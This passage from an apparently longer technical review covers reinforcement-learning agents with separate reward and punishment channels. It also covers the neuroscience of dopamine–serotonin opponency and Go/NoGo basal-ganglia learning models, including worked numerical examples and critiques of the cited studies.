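reward-seeking(a) ∝ pain-avoiding(a) × exp[ηQ⁺(s, a)]

pain-avoiding(a) ∝ reward-seeking(a) × exp[ηQ⁻(s, a)]

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must add up to 1. A small η makes the priors more important, and a large one makes the channel's own values more important.

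During learning, the agent:

1. softens both policies towards uniform, so that every action keeps some probability as a prior;
2. draws an action from a mixture of the reward-seeking and pain-avoiding policies, with extra randomness early in training;
3. splits the reward by its sign and sends the move to one of the two memories;
4. updates Q+ with the pain-avoiding policy as the prior in its backup, and Q− with the reward-seeking policy as the prior; and
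5. recalculates both policies from the new values.

Without the softening in step 1, the priors cause each round to multiply the reward-seeking policy's old probabilities by exp[η(Q⁺ + Q⁻)]. This follows from substituting the second formula into the first. If the values stay the same, repeated rounds concentrate both policies on the action with the highest Q⁺ + Q⁻.

This solves the earlier problem of the missed compromise, in which a mixture of two independent policies never chooses the action with a gain of 7 and a loss of 2. With η = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the coupled reward-seeking policy has a 45% chance of choosing that action after one round and a 99% chance after ten. But choosing the action with the highest sum of the two channels would give the same result without any rounds.

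The priors also change what the loss channel learns. Its backup becomes

r⁻ − (γ/η) log Σ reward-seeking(a′) exp[−ηQ⁻(s′, a′)]

Suppose the agent is at the edge of a cliff, where walking on incurs no loss and stepping off incurs a loss of 1, and η is 10. If the reward-seeking policy picks each action half the time, the value passed back is −0.93 before discounting, close to the worst case of −1. If it steps off 1% of the time, the value is −0.54, and if it steps off once in a million times, the value is −0.002. As the policy becomes less likely to step off, the loss channel records a smaller loss for the cliff, and the method moves from worst-case prediction towards same-policy evaluation.

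Wang and Uchibe treat this as a fault early in learning, because the policies become overconfident before the values are accurate. They therefore mix each prior with a uniform distribution, with weight ε (epsilon) on the uniform part. With ε = 0.6 and two actions, the prior probability of stepping off is at least 0.3, and the value passed back stays at about −0.88 or lower. Mixing preserves the warning about the cliff but also restores some of the caution about falls that the agent would never choose.

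### Grid-world results

In the 2026 experiments, Wang and Uchibe first trained two separate agents in the U-maze, one to seek the goal and one to avoid walls. They then used the agents' policies as fixed priors in a second round of learning. With a small η, the goal-seeking agent followed more cautious routes. As η grew, it returned to the shortcuts it had learned alone.

Next, both channels learned together, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of −0.1 for each collision. At η = 1,000 and without softening, the agent took shortcuts, and its loss channel had learned little about the walls. With ε = 0.3, both gains and losses spread further through the maze, and the agent's routes were safer. Over five runs, ε between 0.3 and 0.6 shortened the path to the goal faster while keeping collisions low. Softening helped most when η was small, where the priors have the most influence.

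In a larger three-room grid of 36 by 19 cells, agents learned from each move as it happened, from a single memory, or from two separate memories. Either kind of memory made learning more stable, and separate memories led to faster improvement and fewer collisions. At small values of η, klMP without separate memories often reverted to risky shortcuts. Agents learned almost the same gains with one memory or two, but their map of losses was much more detailed with two.

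Plain MaxPain also improved with separate memories, so this benefit comes from how the agent samples its experience and does not depend on the policies acting as each other's priors.

### Simulated robot results

Wang and Uchibe then compared klDMP with a deep Q-network, soft Q-learning and softDMP on a simulated TurtleBot3, using the same three types of maze and the same rewards as in 2024. They averaged five runs for each method. All four learned to reach the goal. The deep Q-network took the longest paths and had the most collisions, especially in the three-room maze. Soft Q-learning had far fewer collisions, but took longer paths than the divided agents.

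softDMP reduced collisions quickly early in training. In the three-room maze, it found efficient paths, but its collision rate varied more. klDMP improved slightly more slowly at first, then reached paths of competitive length with steadier collision rates than softDMP. Wang and Uchibe conclude that the benefit of coupling is stability, not speed. They suggest that the priors become more useful as the policies improve, which would also explain the slow start.

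The chosen settings make it doubtful that the coupling caused the difference. klDMP performed best with η = 1,000 and ε = 0.6. If the robot has five actions, as in 2024, softening keeps every prior probability between 0.12 and 0.52, so the prior can make one action at most 4.3 times as probable as another. At η = 1,000, a difference of 0.0015 in Q+ cancels that. Reaching the goal one move later lowers Q+ by about 0.05 if the discount factor is 0.99. The pain-avoiding prior could therefore determine the choice only between actions with almost equal Q+ values, which is most likely early in training. klDMP also has extra network outputs that learn the two policies directly, while the other methods learn only values. Testing an agent with these outputs but uniform priors (ε = 1) would show whether the coupling matters.

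In the 2026 study, Wang and Uchibe tuned only klDMP, testing a range of values for η and ε, and took the other methods' settings from their earlier work. They used η = 10,000 for softDMP and described it as the best setting from 2024, but the 2024 paper lists the best settings with separate memories as 1,000, 100 and 1,000. The robot comparison also left out the original Deep MaxPain. Each method had five runs, and the rankings had already proved sensitive to settings, so better tuning of softDMP might narrow or close the gap.

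## Dopamine and serotonin as opposing signals

MaxPain's separate reward and punishment channels are modelled on the brain, but neuroscientists are not sure the brain has them. If dopamine carries prediction errors for reward, some other signal may do the same for punishment. The usual candidate is serotonin, another chemical messenger that reaches much of the brain. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) reviews drug studies in which boosting serotonin suppressed behaviours that dopamine activates, such as feeding and working for a reward. Researchers call this opposing effect on behaviour opponency. But a signal can oppose dopamine without predicting punishment, so opponency alone does not show that the brain has a separate punishment channel.

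### How much a pause can convey

The biological case for a second system is that dopamine neurons fire only about four times a second at rest, so they have little room to signal a loss by slowing down. Daw and colleagues add that there was no evidence that the cells receiving dopamine could detect such pauses or act on them.

Pauses in dopamine firing may still be enough to signal losses. A pause can last longer for a bigger loss. In a neuron that normally fires four spikes a second, half a second of silence removes two spikes and two seconds removes eight. The receiving cells also respond to many dopamine neurons at once. If 1,000 neurons each slow from four spikes a second to three, the total falls from 4,000 to 3,000, which is much easier to detect than one missing spike.

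Boureau and Dayan (2010), in *Opponency Revisited*, explain that D2, one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, may detect dips in dopamine because it responds to much lower concentrations than the other type, D1. Studies of Parkinson's patients and of genetic differences link D2 receptors to learning which choices lose an expected reward.

Boureau and Dayan conclude that dips in dopamine are unlikely to be the only way the brain learns to predict punishment, as distinct from the loss of a reward. Rats on a drug that blocks dopamine fail to learn to escape a shock. When researchers later test them without the drug or further shocks, the rats slowly begin to make the escape response, so they must have learned while the drug was blocking dopamine that the warning cue was bad.

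### The 2002 model

Daw and colleagues began with tasks that never end. Instead of discounting later rewards, an agent can compare each reward with the long-run average:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r̄ is the average reward per step, and V is the value of a state, measured as the expected sum of later differences from that average. The agent updates the average a little on every step:

r̄ ← ωr + (1 − ω)r̄

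The parameter ω (omega) is small, so r̄ changes slowly. The rest of the error, r + V(s′) − V(s), changes quickly. Daw and colleagues propose that phasic (quick) dopamine responses carry the fast part and that the tonic (background) level of serotonin carries r̄.

The model reproduces a pattern that the psychologists Solomon and Corbit described in 1974. In Daw and colleagues' example, hungry people receive grains of sweet cereal at random times. They enjoy it most at first, then less, and when the cereal stops they are upset for a while. Suppose a grain worth 1 arrives on one step in ten. The average error is 0.1 at the start, when r̄ is 0, and falls to zero as r̄ rises to 0.1. When the cereal stops, r̄ is still 0.1, so the error is −0.1 on every step. With ω = 0.01, this negative error, which corresponds to the disappointment, takes about 70 steps to shrink by half.

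To include punishment, Daw and colleagues add a second average. With losses written as negative numbers, the error becomes

δ = r⁺ + r⁻ − r̄⁺ − r̄⁻ + V(s′) − V(s)

The average loss, r̄⁻, is negative, so subtracting it raises the error. An agent used to shocks therefore treats a step without one as better than expected. Daw and colleagues assign this term to tonic dopamine, partly for symmetry and partly because slow chemical measurements show dopamine rising after foot shocks. In their model, the tonic signals are thus opposite to the phasic ones, with serotonin representing average reward and dopamine average punishment.

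That leaves the phasic part, δₚ = r⁺ + r⁻ + V(s′) − V(s). Daw and colleagues divide it mostly by its sign. If [δₚ]⁺ is the size of a positive error and [δₚ]⁻ the size of a negative one, then

dopamine = m[δₚ]⁺ − (1 − m)[δₚ]⁻ − r̄⁻

serotonin = m[δₚ]⁻ − (1 − m)[δₚ]⁺ + r̄⁺

Both signals are changes from a resting level, and m sets how strictly positive and negative errors are divided between the two systems. Subtracting the second line from the first gives δ for any m. If an expected reward of 1 does not arrive and m = 0.8, dopamine dips by 0.2 and serotonin rises by 0.8. With m = 1, dopamine would not dip, which contradicts the recordings.

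Daw and colleagues described the phasic serotonin signal as speculation, because recordings from serotonin neurons contained only a few hints of it. The symmetric formula also fits some of the dopamine data poorly. Suppose a tone predicts food, except when a light accompanies it. The light then has a negative value that cancels the tone's positive one. If the light appears alone and nothing follows, the outcome is better than the light predicted, so the error is positive, but dopamine neurons did not increase their firing. Daw and colleagues assigned this error to a dip in serotonin instead, and acknowledged that they had no compelling justification.

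The main model also has two signals but only one value, V. It calculates a single prediction error and sends it along two routes, so it does not have separate channels in the sense of a Q+ and a Q−. Daw and colleagues suggest a version with two values, each learning mainly from one of the two signals, but only in their discussion section.

Separate positive and negative values could explain why an apparently unlearned response can return on its own. If a tone predicts food worth 1 and the food then stops, a single value falls to 0 and the association is lost. With two values, the positive one can stay at 1 while the negative one moves to −1, so the original association survives even though the total is 0.

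The only bad event was that the food stopped, so this negative value does not predict punishment. The two values would also keep growing in opposite directions when rewards are random, as in any agent that splits prediction errors by sign. A blend with m = 0.8 only slows this growth.

### From good and bad to go and stop

Drugs that raise serotonin treat depression, and a diet that removes tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, can bring symptoms back in people who have recovered. This is puzzling if serotonin signals bad outcomes, because lowering it should then improve mood. In *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*, Dayan and Huys (2008) try to resolve the puzzle by proposing that serotonin inhibits actions and thoughts that lead toward bad outcomes.

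Dayan and Huys model a train of thought as a random walk through 800 internal states. Half of these lead mostly to good outcomes and half mostly to bad ones. Each state has eight links, six of which lead to states in the same half. When a train of thought reaches a state with a negative value V, it continues with probability exp(kV), and otherwise stops and restarts somewhere else. Here k is the strength of serotonin. With k = 20, the value they used, a train that reaches a state worth −0.1 continues 14% of the time.

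After 20,000 trains of thought, the model's values for bad states were too optimistic because it had rarely explored them. Dayan and Huys then removed the brake that represented serotonin. The share of time the model spent in the good half of the internal states fell from 55% to 50%, the average outcome became slightly negative, and bad outcomes were much worse than the model predicted. A drop in serotonin can therefore make experience worse even if serotonin responds to bad prospects.

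Dayan and Huys also cite an experiment in which people pressed one of two buttons in response to a picture. One button was paired with a symbolic reward and the other with a symbolic punishment, whether or not the press was correct. People made more mistakes on the punishment button, but this difference disappeared when the researchers lowered participants' serotonin. Since accuracy did not affect the outcome, the extra mistakes look like reluctance to act rather than a learned way of avoiding punishment.

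Boureau and Dayan developed this into a scheme with two axes, one from punishment to reward and the other from inhibition to action. Animals easily learn to act to get a reward or to hold back to avoid a punishment, and the brain's Go and NoGo pathways seem to have these pairings built in. Learning to act to avoid a punishment or to hold back to get a reward is harder. In many older experiments the two axes changed together, so an effect of serotonin on inhibition could be mistaken for an effect on punishment.

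Boureau and Dayan explain how animals learn to escape by letting the zero point for judging outcomes move with the animal's expectations. If a rat expects a shock worth −1 and jumps to safety, the outcome of 0 is 1 better than expected. Dopamine can then reinforce jumping, just as it would if the rat had received a reward. This removes one reason for a separate loss channel, but something must still predict the shock.

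The scheme also reverses the tonic signals proposed in 2002. Animals act faster and more vigorously when rewards are frequent, and this depends on dopamine levels in the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions. Boureau and Dayan reason that when the average reward is high, an animal misses more reward by wasting time, so a signal for average reward should energise behaviour.

| Signal | Daw and colleagues, 2002 | Boureau and Dayan, 2010 |
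|---|---|---|
| Phasic dopamine | Better-than-expected outcomes | Better-than-expected outcomes, including escape from danger |
| Tonic dopamine | Average punishment | Average of rewards and of punishments the animal can control |
| Phasic serotonin | Worse-than-expected outcomes (speculative) | Perhaps worse-than-expected punishments, but the evidence is unclear |
| Tonic serotonin | Average reward | Average punishment, which favours keeping still |

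Some evidence supports the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable punishment. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defence, describes an experiment on pairs of animals in which only one could limit the shocks by making an escape response. After an hour, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, appeared to have risen in the animal with control and fallen in its partner. Boureau and Dayan mention that dopamine in the prefrontal cortex rises even when an animal cannot escape, which fits the distinction less well.

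### Salience and value from the same two signals

Boureau and Dayan point out that when the difference between two opposing signals represents net value, their sum can represent something else. Montague and colleagues propose that the sum represents salience, meaning how much an event matters, whether it is good or bad.

Unlike the main model of 2002, theirs has a separate value function for each system, so each has its own prediction error. Let P be the error for reward, and let N be the error for punishment, counted as positive when the punishment is worse than expected. In the notation of the earlier sections, P is δ⁺ and N is −δ⁻. The two combinations are

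value: P − N = δ⁺ + δ⁻

salience: P + N = δ⁺ − δ⁻

The first line is the scalar prediction error from the equivalence result. A cell that responds to the difference between dopamine and serotonin therefore receives what a scalar agent would calculate, while a cell that responds to their sum receives information that a scalar agent discards. If an unexpected reward of 1 and an unexpected shock of 1 arrive together, the value error is 0, as if nothing had happened, but the salience signal is 2.

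However, the sum is an imperfect measure of salience. If an expected reward of 1 does not arrive, P is −1 and N is 0, so the sum is lower than when nothing surprising happens. In the 2002 formulas, the phasic signals add up to (2m − 1) times the size of the error, so with m = 0.8 a missing reward of 1 gives 0.6, the same as an unexpected one. But the model combines gains and losses before it calculates the error, so its sum, unlike P + N, is zero when a reward and a shock cancel out.

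Montague and colleagues also consider what happens when the two types of neuron release each other's chemical, which studies show is possible. Let p be the fraction of dopamine that stays in the reward system and q the fraction of serotonin that stays in the punishment system:

dopamine = pP + (1 − q)N

serotonin = (1 − p)P + qN

The sum is still P + N, but the difference becomes (2p − 1)P − (2q − 1)N. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the difference is 0.8P − 0.4N, so losses count half as much as gains. Leakage between the systems could therefore have the same effect as the weights in split Q-learning. Montague and colleagues proposed the mixing to explain dopamine recordings from Parkinson's patients in a betting game, but they call the supporting data scant.

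### Opposition during reward learning in mice

Researchers could not directly test how dopamine and serotonin interact until they could control both systems in the same animal. Wu Tsai Neuro, a neuroscience institute at Stanford, describes two competing hypotheses. According to the synergy hypothesis, dopamine deals with short-term rewards and serotonin with long-term benefits. According to the opponency hypothesis, the two oppose each other.

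Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues (2025), in *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin*, developed mice in which they could record and manipulate both dopamine and serotonin neurons. In the nucleus accumbens, rewards increased dopamine signalling and decreased serotonin signalling. They then used light to weaken these responses while the mice learned that a cue predicted a reward. Weakening either response alone caused modest deficits, but weakening both severely disrupted learning. Producing both responses artificially was enough to teach the mice a new association, and it reinforced behaviour more strongly than producing either alone.

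The Transmitter's *Dopamine 'gas pedal' and serotonin 'brake' team up to accelerate learning* reports that the team weakened both responses by suppressing the dopamine neurons and stimulating the serotonin neurons. These mice also drank less sugar water, the reward in the task, so they may have learned poorly partly because they found it less rewarding. In another test, mice preferred the corner of a room where dopamine rose and serotonin fell to corners where only one of these changes happened.

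In a follow-up study, *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons*, Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for where the two signals converge. They recorded from the two main types of output cell in slices of the mouse accumbens. D1 cells carry the D1 dopamine receptor and belong to the Go pathway, and D2 cells carry the D2 receptor and belong to the NoGo pathway. These cells are normally silent in a slice, so the researchers first made them fire with chemicals that block potassium channels.

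| Added to the slice | D1 cells | D2 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | More firing (12 cells, 4 mice) | Less firing (14 cells, 4 mice) |
| Serotonin | No significant change (20 cells, 6 mice) | More firing (22 cells, 9 mice) |

Blocking two types of serotonin receptor, 2A and 2C, eliminated serotonin's effect on D2 cells. The researchers also infused escitalopram, which raises serotonin, into the accumbens of living mice and then looked for a protein that marks recently active cells. The active cells were mostly D1 cells in the three mice that received only saline and mostly D2 cells in the five that received escitalopram.

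These results suggest why the two reward responses work better together. When a reward arrives, rising dopamine inhibits the D2 cells and falling serotonin removes a source of excitation, so both changes weaken the NoGo pathway.

The researchers tested the effect on behaviour with cocaine, which releases both chemicals. They used gene editing to disable the 2C receptor in either D1 or D2 cells, gave the mice a small dose of cocaine in one compartment on each of three days, and then let them choose where to spend their time. Ten mice without working 2C receptors in their D2 cells preferred the cocaine side more strongly than eight control mice did. Disabling the receptor in D1 cells made no difference, also in a comparison of ten mice with eight controls. Serotonin therefore appears to limit cocaine's rewarding effect by exciting D2 cells.

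The opposition may not extend far beyond this circuit. *Striatal dopamine and serotonin release operate largely in parallel* reports that one chemical has only limited influence on the release of the other. This is compatible with the 2026 study, in which the two signals meet at the receiving cells. Browne, Abela and colleagues (2018) found in *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons inhibit operant responding for reward* that serotonin neurons made animals work less for rewards by acting in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, and not in the accumbens.

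Patience does not seem to depend on serotonin in the accumbens either. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* reports that five mice waiting for a reward that never came gave up after an average of 10.97 seconds, with or without stimulation of serotonin in the accumbens. Robert Malenka, who led the 2025 study, told The Transmitter that he does not believe his team has found a general principle.

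### Whether serotonin signals punishment

The mouse experiments show that serotonin opposes dopamine when animals learn about rewards, but not that it predicts punishment, because the mice were learning about sugar water, cocaine and artificial stimulation of their own neurons. A fall in serotonin at a reward could be an inverted copy of the dopamine signal. Such a copy would help with the problem of slow firing rates, since a disappointment could raise serotonin while lowering dopamine. But it would add no information about losses beyond what the dopamine signal already carries.

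One result from the same project is evidence against the idea that a rise in serotonin in the accumbens signals punishment. *Convergent dopamine and serotonin reward signals govern associative learning*, the doctoral thesis behind the 2025 study, reports that weakening both reward responses disrupted learning but was not inherently aversive. If the rise signaled punishment, the mice should have disliked having their serotonin neurons stimulated while their dopamine neurons were suppressed. However, the stimulation may have been too weak to be unpleasant, and serotonin could still signal punishment in other parts of the brain.

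Serotonin neurons also respond to too many things to be a pure loss channel. Boureau and Dayan cite recordings in which these neurons fire in response to pain. They also cite recordings from the dorsal raphe, the main source of serotonin in the striatum, in which neurons respond to reward and to a wide range of sights, sounds and movements. Not every neuron in the dorsal raphe releases serotonin, so some of these responses may come from other cells.

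Experiments in which animals can use light to stimulate their own serotonin neurons have given mixed results. In *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement*, mice from one genetic line worked for the stimulation, but mice from a second line did not. In an earlier study, mice from the first line had not worked for it either. The effect may depend on which part of the dorsal raphe the light reaches, and the reward may come from dopamine neurons that the dorsal raphe excites. Either way, animals should not work to activate neurons that signal only punishment.

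Serotonin is also not necessary for all learning about danger. Boureau and Dayan describe mice genetically engineered to have no serotonin in the brain. After receiving shocks in a place, these mice learn to fear it more strongly than normal mice do. However, they developed without serotonin, so other systems may have compensated for its absence.

The opposition may extend beyond good and bad outcomes. *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making* reports that in one person, dopamine responses varied with how probable an event was, and serotonin responses varied in the opposite direction.

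An experiment would need to include punishments to show that serotonin acts as a loss channel. The serotonin signal should rise at an unexpected shock, shift to a cue that predicts the shock, and dip if the predicted shock does not come. It should also stay the same when only the size of a reward changes. The serotonin signal in the mouse nucleus accumbens seems to fail this test, because it falls when a reward arrives.

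Drug studies in people are a weaker test. If the two systems were simple opposites, L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and citalopram, which raises serotonin, should push learning in opposite directions. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* (Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues, 2013) found that the drugs had different but not opposite effects on learning from reward and punishment. This counts against opponency as a general rule, but not against the mouse results, because a pill changes serotonin throughout the brain for hours, whereas the responses in the mice were brief and confined to one region. Serotonin also has at least 14 types of receptor, some of which increase dopamine release while others reduce it, so citalopram's overall effect is hard to predict.

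## Go and NoGo pathways: dividing by better or worse than expected

Dopamine alone may be enough for the brain to learn from both good and bad outcomes. Rises in dopamine could train one set of neurons and dips another, so that a single prediction error updates two sets of action weights. One set increases when an outcome is better than expected, and the other increases when it is worse. Most models of the Go and NoGo pathways use some form of this division.

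Both pathways start in the striatum, which receives input from the cortex about the situation and the possible actions. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain regions whose output nuclei normally hold back movement by inhibiting the thalamus. Go neurons, which carry D1 receptors, inhibit these output nuclei and so release the action. NoGo neurons, which carry D2 receptors, reach the same nuclei by a longer route with an extra inhibitory step, so they suppress the action. Dopamine excites Go neurons and inhibits NoGo neurons. It also guides learning. Connections onto active Go neurons strengthen when dopamine rises, and those onto active NoGo neurons strengthen when it falls.

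### The OpAL model

Collins and Frank, in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, turned this circuit into a simple algorithm. A "critic" predicts the outcome, V, and two "actors" store a Go weight, G, and a NoGo weight, N, for each action. After each outcome r, the prediction error is δ = r − V, and all three numbers change:

V ← V + αδ

G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

Each line can have its own learning rate. Both weights are positive numbers, so the agent subtracts N when it scores an action:

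score = β_G G − β_N N

The agent usually picks the action with the highest score but sometimes picks others. The larger β_G and β_N are, the more closely its choices follow the scores.

Suppose that G and N start at 1, the critic starts at 0.5 and every learning rate is 0.2. Three tries of the same action might go as follows:

| Outcome | δ | New V | New G | New N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | +0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
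| Reward of 1 | +0.40 | 0.68 | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| Nothing | −0.68 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

The third outcome raises N although the agent lost nothing, so N is a record of disappointment and not a Q−.

### Why each weight multiplies its own update

Without the factors G and N in the updates, each error would change the two weights by equal and opposite amounts. Weights that started at 1 would always add up to 2, so the second weight would add no information to the first. With the factors, the same error changes a larger weight more, so changes compound.

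To see the effect, suppose that the critic's prediction stays at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, each reward multiplies G by 1.1 and N by 0.9, and each missing reward does the opposite. After 20 tries of each option, the weights are:

| Chance of reward | G | N | G − N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.01 | 0.27 | 2.74 |
| 70% | 2.02 | 0.41 | 1.61 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 2.02 | −1.61 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 3.01 | −2.74 |

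The Go weights of the two good options differ by 1.00, but those of the two bad options differ by only 0.13. The NoGo weights show the opposite pattern. The Go store is therefore better for distinguishing between good options, and the NoGo store for distinguishing between bad ones.

Compounding also has the drawback that both weights shrink toward zero once the critic predicts well. Positive and negative errors then balance, and an error of +0.5 followed by one of −0.5 multiplies both weights by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 100 such pairs, both weights have fallen to 37% of their original size.

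### OpAL*: dopamine that follows the reward rate

Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, propose that the brain uses dopamine to favour whichever store is better suited to the environment. Their model, OpAL*, sets the two weights in the score to

β_G = β(1 + ρ) and β_N = β(1 − ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the dopamine level at the time of choice, relative to a neutral level of 0. Neither weight can fall below zero. In the example above, with β = 1, the scores of the 80% and 70% options differ by 1.13 when ρ is 0 and by 1.56 when ρ is 0.5. But raising ρ to 0.5 shrinks the difference between the 30% and 20% options to 0.70, and those options need a ρ of −0.5 to reach 1.56.

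The agent estimates the overall reward rate by counting rewarded and unrewarded outcomes across all its actions. Once this estimate is more than one standard deviation from 0.5, the agent sets ρ to k × (reward rate − 0.5), where k is a constant. To stop the weights from vanishing, OpAL* also divides prediction errors by the range of possible rewards and lowers the actors' learning rates as the reward-rate estimate becomes more certain.

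Jaskir and Frank tested OpAL* on bandit tasks with one best option. In the rich tasks, the best option was rewarded 80% of the time and the others 70%. In the lean tasks, the rates were 30% and 20%. They compared OpAL* with a version that held dopamine constant (ρ = 0) and a version without the multiplying factors, across more than 1,000 combinations of settings. On average, OpAL* chose the best option more often than either, except that it tied with the version without the factors after 1,000 trials of the simplest lean task. As the number of options in the lean tasks rose from two to six, its advantage roughly doubled against the constant-dopamine version and tripled against the version without the factors.

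Much of the benefit came from the multiplying factors. With six options, the version with constant dopamine performed about equally well in rich and lean tasks. The version without the factors, even at its best settings, chose the best option with an average probability of about 60% in the rich task but only 32% in the lean one over 250 trials.

OpAL* also did better than Q-learning and an "upper confidence bound" agent (a simpler relative of LinUCB) in both the rich task with two options and the lean task with six, even when each agent had its best settings for the task. Its lead was larger in the lean task.

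Jaskir and Frank explain this by the trade-off between exploring options and exploiting the best one found so far. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with a value of 0.5 for every option. In a rich task, the value of the best option rises towards 0.8 as the agent chooses it, so the agent tends to keep choosing it. In a lean task, the value of the best option falls towards 0.3, below the starting value of the untried options, so the agent keeps switching until it has learned how bad they all are. In OpAL*, repeated disappointments compound in the NoGo weights, so the worst options stand out well before the critic's predictions are accurate.

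The claim that OpAL* avoids the trade-off is too strong. The agent still has to explore until it is confident about the reward rate, and Jaskir and Frank acknowledge that a wrong estimate can hurt performance. Q-learning's difficulty in lean tasks also depends on its starting values. If they were 0, trying the best option could only raise its value above that of untried options, although the agent might then settle too early on a worse option.

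The dopamine signal in these simulations also acted more like a switch than a gentle adjustment. With Jaskir and Frank's setting of k = 20, a reward rate of 0.25 gives ρ = −5, so the Go store has no influence and the NoGo store has six times its neutral weight. This changes which store controls choices and also makes those choices much less random. To separate the two effects, they compared OpAL* with an agent whose dopamine signal increased both weights together. OpAL* did better in rich tasks and learned faster in lean ones, so the choice of store does seem to matter.

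They also used OpAL* to explain an experiment in which rats chose between a small certain reward and a gamble with the same average reward. Stimulating D2 neurons at the moment of choice made risk-seeking rats gamble less and did not affect risk-averse rats. Lowering ρ in OpAL* also reduced gambling, mainly when the model had been risk-seeking. A rival model with one value and two learning rates wrongly predicted that risk-averse rats would gamble more. But this prediction came from modeling the stimulation as almost random choice, so the experiment is stronger evidence against that assumption than against using a single value.

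### Average and spread

Two stores that learn from the same error can also record how variable an outcome is. Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, drop the multiplying factors. In their model, positive errors increase only G, negative errors increase only N, and both weights decay a little on every trial:

G ← G + α[δ]⁺ − dG

N ← N + α[δ]⁻ − dN

Here [δ]⁺ and [δ]⁻ are the sizes of positive and negative errors, d is the rate of decay, and the prediction is G − N. The decay stops G and N from growing without limit.

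On average, the weights stop changing when

G − N = average reward × α/(α + d)

G + N = (α/d) × average size of the error

Take the earlier action that gives +10 or +4 with equal probability, and compare it with a certain reward of 7. With α = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the weights settle around these values:

| Reward | G | N | G − N | G + N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or +4 | 18.2 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 30 |
| Always 7 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

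The difference is the same for both actions because their average rewards are equal, but the sum is much larger for the action with the variable reward. The sum is an imperfect measure of spread because it should be zero for the certain reward but isn't. Decay keeps the prediction slightly below 7, so there is always a small prediction error.

Changing the dopamine level then changes the agent's attitude to risk. If the agent multiplies G by 1.2 and N by 0.8, the variable action scores 12.4 and the certain one 7.6. If it swaps the multipliers, they score 0.4 and 5.1. Mikhael and Bogacz connect this to the compulsive gambling that some Parkinson's patients develop on drugs that mimic dopamine, which can stop when they come off the medication. The variable action never brings a loss but still has a NoGo weight of 11.8, so a risk-averse agent is avoiding variability rather than harm.

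### Payoffs and costs

Under some conditions, the NoGo store can learn actual costs. Möller and Bogacz (2019), in *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions*, consider a rat that presses a lever for food. The effort comes first and causes a negative error, which strengthens N. The food then causes a positive error, which strengthens G.

If prediction errors changed the weights G and N by equal and opposite amounts, learning from the food would cancel learning from the effort. Möller and Bogacz therefore reduce the effect of negative errors on G and of positive errors on N by a factor ε, and let both weights decay. They use half of G − N as the prediction because each action brings two outcomes. In one simulation, outcomes of −20 and +20 alternated, and both weights settled near 20.

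The method works because the payoff and the cost can be calculated from the average outcome and the spread around it. Suppose pressing the lever costs 4 and the food is worth 10. The average of the two outcomes, −4 and 10, is 3, and each is 7 away from it. Adding the average and the spread gives the payoff, 3 + 7 = 10, and subtracting the average from the spread gives the cost, 7 − 3 = 4. The model learns the payoff as G and the cost as N if decay is weak compared with learning and ε has the matching value, slightly below 1. When the outcomes follow a fixed order, the learning rate must also be small.

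The model cannot recover the cost if effort and food arrive in the same time step, and neither can an agent that divides outcomes by sign. The model can also learn a cost that does not exist. If an option gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, the average reward is 1 and the average distance from it is 1.8. G therefore approaches 2.8 and N approaches 0.8, while an agent that divided outcomes by sign would have a Q+ of 1 and a Q− of 0. N matches the true cost only when the outcomes are a payoff and a cost that occur equally often.

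Möller and Bogacz applied the model to an experiment with haloperidol, a drug that blocks D2 receptors. Rats could press a lever for tasty pellets or eat ordinary lab chow for free. Untreated rats ate 7.2 g of pellets and 3.9 g of chow, while rats on the drug ate 2.1 g and 7 g. When the pellets were free too, both groups ate almost only pellets, so the drug had not made the pellets unappealing. In the fitted model, the drug increases the weight on costs by about a quarter, which can reverse a close decision. If the lever has a payoff of 10 and a cost of 4, and chow has a payoff of 5.5 and no cost, the drug lowers the lever's net value from 6 to 5, below the chow's 5.5. The model can reproduce the result, but Möller and Bogacz chose its settings to match the same data.

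Jaskir and Frank object that in this model the Go store is best at distinguishing poor options, rather than good ones, as in OpAL. Parkinson's patients distinguish poor options better when off medication and good options better when on it, which fits OpAL. Jaskir and Frank also found that the payoff-and-cost model, like Q-learning, learned more slowly in lean tasks.

### Giving each pathway its own representation

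All these models give both stores the same description of the situation. *Opponent Learning with Different Representations in the Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits* (Morita, Shimomura and Kawaguchi, 2023) tested whether an agent benefits from giving each store a different description. Evidence is mixed on whether the two pathways receive different inputs from the cortex.

One of the agent's two systems stored a separate value for each location. The other used a successor representation, which describes a location by how often the agent expects to visit every other location from there, with later visits counting for less. This system learned a weight for each location, so finding a reward in one place immediately raised the value of every place that usually led to it. The agent averaged the two systems' values and calculated one prediction error, but each system had its own learning rates for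 positive and negative errors.

The agent searched a 5 × 5 grid for a reward that could appear in nine places. For 500 steps at a time, one place received the reward 60% of the time and the others 5% each, and then the favoured place changed. The agent did well, compared with other combinations, when the successor system learned mainly from positive errors and the location-by-location system mainly from negative ones. This is possibly because an unexpected reward then raised the values of squares across the grid, while a missing reward mainly lowered the value of the empty square, so the agent did not avoid the whole area.

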